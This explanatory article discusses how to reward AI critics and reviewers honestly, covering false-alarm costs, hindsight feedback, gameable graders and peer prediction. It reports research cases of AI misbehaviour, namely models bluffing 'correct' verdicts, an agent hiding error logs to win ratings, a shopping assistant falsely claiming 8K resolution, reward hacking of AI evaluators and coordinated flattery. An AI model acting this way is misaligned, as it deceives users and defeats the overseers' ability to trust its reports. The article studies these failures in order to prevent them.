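How much a false alarm should cost depends on the reader's time. OpenAI later trained a code reviewer for everyday use, and Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the value of a comment as

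P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose the objection about Christmas has an 80% chance of being right and would save our writer five hours if it is. Checking it takes six minutes, and a false alarm would waste an hour. The objection is then worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.1 − 0.2 × 1 = 3.7 hours. A remark about a comma is worth −3 minutes if it is certainly right but saves three minutes and takes six to check. OpenAI chose to let its reviewer miss some bugs because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms.

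Rewards based on checkable faults can also make a model too lenient. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small models to judge whether short Python functions were correct. A model that called a function buggy had to give an input that made the function fail, and a program checked the input. Tests can show that a function fails, but not that it never will. To imitate bugs that tests miss, the researchers rewarded the verdict "correct" without checking it. On a buggy function, a model was always rewarded for the false verdict, but was rewarded for the true one only if it found such an input.

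An assistant that evaluates essays could face the same choice. Suppose it always gets a reward of 1 for saying "nearly ready", while an objection gets 1.5 if an editor confirms it and 0 otherwise. If editors confirm half of its objections to flawed essays, objecting gets an average reward of 0.75, so training favours "nearly ready". The assistant would become lenient even though nobody had rewarded it for being pleasant. The company would have to raise the reward for a confirmed objection above 2 to make objecting the better choice.

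Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on code, logic puzzles and school maths. Whenever the average reward was higher for honesty than for bluffing, the models did not end up bluffing. But rewarding honesty too heavily caused the opposite error. When the average reward for the true verdict on buggy functions was three times that for the bluff, both code models called about half of the correct functions buggy. When it was twice as high, they did not become harsher on correct functions.

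The right reward also changes during training, because a model that gets better at proving faults needs less encouragement to report them. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a large reward and reducing it later. In their logic puzzles, this kept a model mostly honest at a reward level that made it bluff when used from the start.

### Rewarding the improvement

An author may be unable to act on a correct objection, so a company could reward a review for how the work turns out afterwards. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a critic model this way on programming problems. One model writes a program, the critic comments on it, and the first model revises it. A computer then runs the revised program, and the critic earns 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The researchers had the critic write several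 critiques of each program and trained it to make the more successful ones more likely.

On a set of difficult competition problems, the first model solved 7.9% without help and 8.4% after criticism from an untrained copy of itself. With the trained critic it solved 11.8%, rising to 16.2% after five rounds of criticism and revision. The critic also helped a stronger model, GPT-4o, which went from 20.6% to 25.5% after five rounds.

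Suppose a reliable editor scores each draft of our writer's essay from 0 to 10, and the reward is the gain in score after the writer revises. The scores in the table are invented.

| Essay and review | Before | After | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed essay, flattering review suggests a livelier opening | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Flawed essay, candid review leads her to find the previous year's takings | 4 | 8 | 4 |
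| Flawed essay, candid review, but she rejects the objection | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Sound essay, review correctly calls it ready | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Sound essay, review invents a fault and she "fixes" it | 9 | 7 | −2 |

The candid review now earns much more than the flattering one if she acts on it. But correctly calling an essay ready earns nothing. A company could reward the final score instead of the gain, but then any harmless comment on a sound essay would earn 9.

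In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained critics of maths solutions using rewards based only on the results of revision. None of the rewards they tried taught critics to recognise both right and wrong answers reliably. When the reward was the correctness of the final answer, or the change in correctness, critics too often encouraged the solver to leave wrong answers alone. When they mainly rewarded turning wrong answers into right ones, critics caused the solver to spoil more answers that had been right.

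To fix this, the researchers first rewarded the critic for correctly saying whether an answer was right. They then added the reward for successful revisions and kept a smaller reward for correct verdicts. On one set of maths problems, a model solved 45.7% without a critic, 53.9% with a critic trained by Xie and colleagues' method, and 58.4% with the new critic. The new critic's verdicts were right 85.2% of the time, compared with 71.4% for Xie and colleagues' critic. *RefCritic* (2025) similarly rewards both accurate judgments and useful comments.

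A revision may also be good for reasons unrelated to the review. Our writer might notice the November closure herself while rewriting her opening, and the flattering review would get the credit. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) therefore keeps a critique for training only if the revised answer is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) extended this idea to creative writing and research reports, which have no answer key. An AI judge reads the instructions, the draft, the critique and the revision, then gives a score from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the writer followed the critique, and whether that aspect of the draft improved. A critic trained on these scores helped more than an untrained critic about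 15 times its size.

Kim and colleagues also found that critiques by larger models looked better to an AI judge but hardly improved the revisions on average. Larger writing models made better use of the same critiques. The value of a comment depends partly on the writer who receives it. Even excellent advice, such as collecting figures from ten other streets, may not help our writer if she has two days left.

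Waiting for real authors to revise is slow, so *Closing the Loop* (2024) trained models to imitate how students revise their writing after feedback, then used the quality of the imitated revisions to train a feedback model. However, a simulated student may accept an objection that a real author would resent, so the feedback model might never learn how to persuade a proud author.

### What an author cannot see

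Authors who rate a review immediately have to judge it by what they can see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses how this affects training, assuming that raters reward what they believe has happened. In one example, an AI agent installs software and the user reads the log. The agent can run the installation normally, which logs any errors, or add an instruction that discards error messages. An empty log can then mean either that nothing went wrong or that the agent hid the errors.

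Suppose the user gives 1 for a successful installation and −1 for a failure, and thinks there is a 20% chance that an empty log hides a failure. She rates the empty log at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. An agent whose installation has failed scores −1 if it shows the errors and 0.6 if it hides them. The gap narrows as she becomes more suspicious, but the agent still scores higher by hiding errors unless she is certain that an empty log means failure. Her suspicion also lowers the scores of agents whose logs are empty because everything worked.

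If the assistant's review doesn't mention Christmas shopping, our writer can't tell from it whether her evidence is sound or the assistant has left out the problem, so she may reward the omission.

### Waiting for the outcome

A company could let her see the consequences before she rates the review. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of hindsight feedback mainly on a shopping assistant. A customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The assistant can see the features of three products, but the customer has to ask about them. After the conversation the customer buys one or none, and then rates the assistant.

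A large language model played the customers, and smaller models were trained on its ratings. Immediate ratings came before the simulated customers learned whether the product met their needs, and hindsight ratings came after. Training on immediate ratings made customers more satisfied but worse off, and one assistant learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. Training on hindsight ratings improved both satisfaction and results.

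Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the two kinds of assistant. Everyone rated the assistant immediately, and again after buyers learned whether the product was suitable. The researchers scored an unsuitable purchase −1, no purchase 0, and a suitable purchase up to 1, depending on its price.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
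| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant.

Our writer would have to wait for the magazine's reply before rating the review. Suppose she gives it a 5 if the magazine accepts her essay and a 2 if it doesn't, and that the magazine accepts 10% of essays as flawed as hers and 40% of properly revised ones. The flattering review would average 2.3 and the candid one 3.2, even if she would have rated them 5 and 3 immediately. But the candid review would still get a 2 in most cases because magazines turn down good essays too, which is the usual objection to holding people accountable for outcomes. The company would need many such ratings to tell the two kinds of review apart.

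Outcomes also expose false praise more readily than false criticism. In the shopping study, people who didn't buy anything learned nothing further. Likewise, if a harsh review persuades an author to abandon a good essay, she never learns that the magazine would have accepted it. An assistant trained only on visible outcomes could become too discouraging.

Liang and colleagues simulated the consequences during training, so they didn't have to wait for real ones or let real people make bad decisions. They argue that the simulated outcome should depend on the user's decision and the state of the world, not on what the assistant claimed, so that the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes. In the shopping experiment, a list of product features determined what was true, but no such list exists for an essay. A simulated editor who overlooked the Christmas problem would accept the essay,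 and the flattering review would earn a 5.

A quicker measure is whether developers act on comments. Developers changed their code after 52.7% of the comments from the reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues describe. A code change is harder to get than a thumbs-up, but it shows only that the developer found the comment worth acting on, and developers can also be persuaded by a comment that is wrong.

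### Graders that can be pleased

Measuring whether an essay has improved requires a grader, and the grader may have its own preferences. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), for example, rewards a critique according to whether the revised answer is preferred to the original. This is a better test than asking whether someone liked the critique, but the reward still depends on a preference.

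Suppose an AI grader misses the Christmas problem and gives our writer's draft 7 out of 10. After the flattering review, she adds a livelier opening, and the grader gives the new version 8. After the candid review, she instead drops the claim about shop takings and admits that the evidence is thin. The grader rates this version as less persuasive and gives it 6.5. The flattering review therefore scores 1 and the candid one −0.5, even though the writer's approval didn't affect either score.

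Pan, He and colleagues (2024) observed this kind of divergence in essays in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. One language model repeatedly revised an essay in response to scores and comments from another. The AI evaluator's scores rose while human annotators' scores fell. Neither model was trained between rounds, so a model can drift towards what a grader scores highly within a single exchange.

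Even a program's tests can accept bad work. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programs that tests had apparently rewarded by mistake, and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. More thorough tests removed the inflated scores. *ExecuCritic* (2026), which ties a critic's reward to the results of running programs, reports no sign that the critic exploited that reward. But the method needs runnable tests for every task, so it wouldn't work for an essay about city centres.

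### Paying for informative disagreement

Even experts would not agree on the right verdict for some work. Peer prediction can pay evaluators without an agreed verdict by rewarding each report according to how well it helps predict another evaluator's report on the same work. This differs from paying people to agree, which would encourage everyone to give the most common answer.

Suppose 30% of essays have a serious problem with their evidence. A careful reader objects to 80% of those essays and, mistakenly, to 10% of the others, so readers object to 31% of essays overall. If one reader objects, the chance that a second, independent reader also objects rises from 31% to 64%. If the first does not, it falls to 16%. One common scoring rule pays the first reader

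log(probability of the second report, given the first ÷ its probability beforehand)

With natural logarithms, the payments are:

| First reader's report | Second reader objects | Second reader does not object |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.73 | −0.66 |
| Does not object | −0.66 | 0.20 |

Suppose the first reader notices the Christmas problem. If she reports it, she earns 0.23 on average, because the second reader will probably object too. If she flatters the author instead, she loses 0.35 on average. A reader who finds nothing wrong earns 0.06 by saying so and loses 0.43 by inventing a fault. In both cases the reader does better by reporting honestly, and the company doesn't need to know whether the essay is sound.

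This result requires each reader to expect the other to be honest. If both always call essays ready, each earns 0.20 every time, more than honest readers average. Some later versions avoid this by comparing reports across many pieces of work, so giving the same answer every time earns nothing. The company must also know roughly how often readers object and how closely their reports are related.

Written reviews make those probabilities harder to estimate, because two readers almost never use the same words. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) proposes using a language model to estimate how likely one review is, given another. Its proof that reviewers benefit from honesty requires the model's predictions to be close to the true probabilities, which the paper calls a strong assumption.

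*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to AI models. It scores one model's answer by how much that answer helps a second model predict a third model's answer. The resulting rankings can be used to train models, and the method resisted deceptive answers in the paper's tests. But if the models share a blind spot, their reports on an essay will predict each other well and still omit the Christmas problem. A rare insight also scores low, because it barely helps predict what less perceptive readers will report.

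An author's opinion of her own work could also undermine the scheme. If every evaluator reads that our writer considers this her best work, each can guess that the others will be tempted to call it nearly ready. They can then use her remark to coordinate on flattery without communicating, so the company would have to remove it before asking for their reports.
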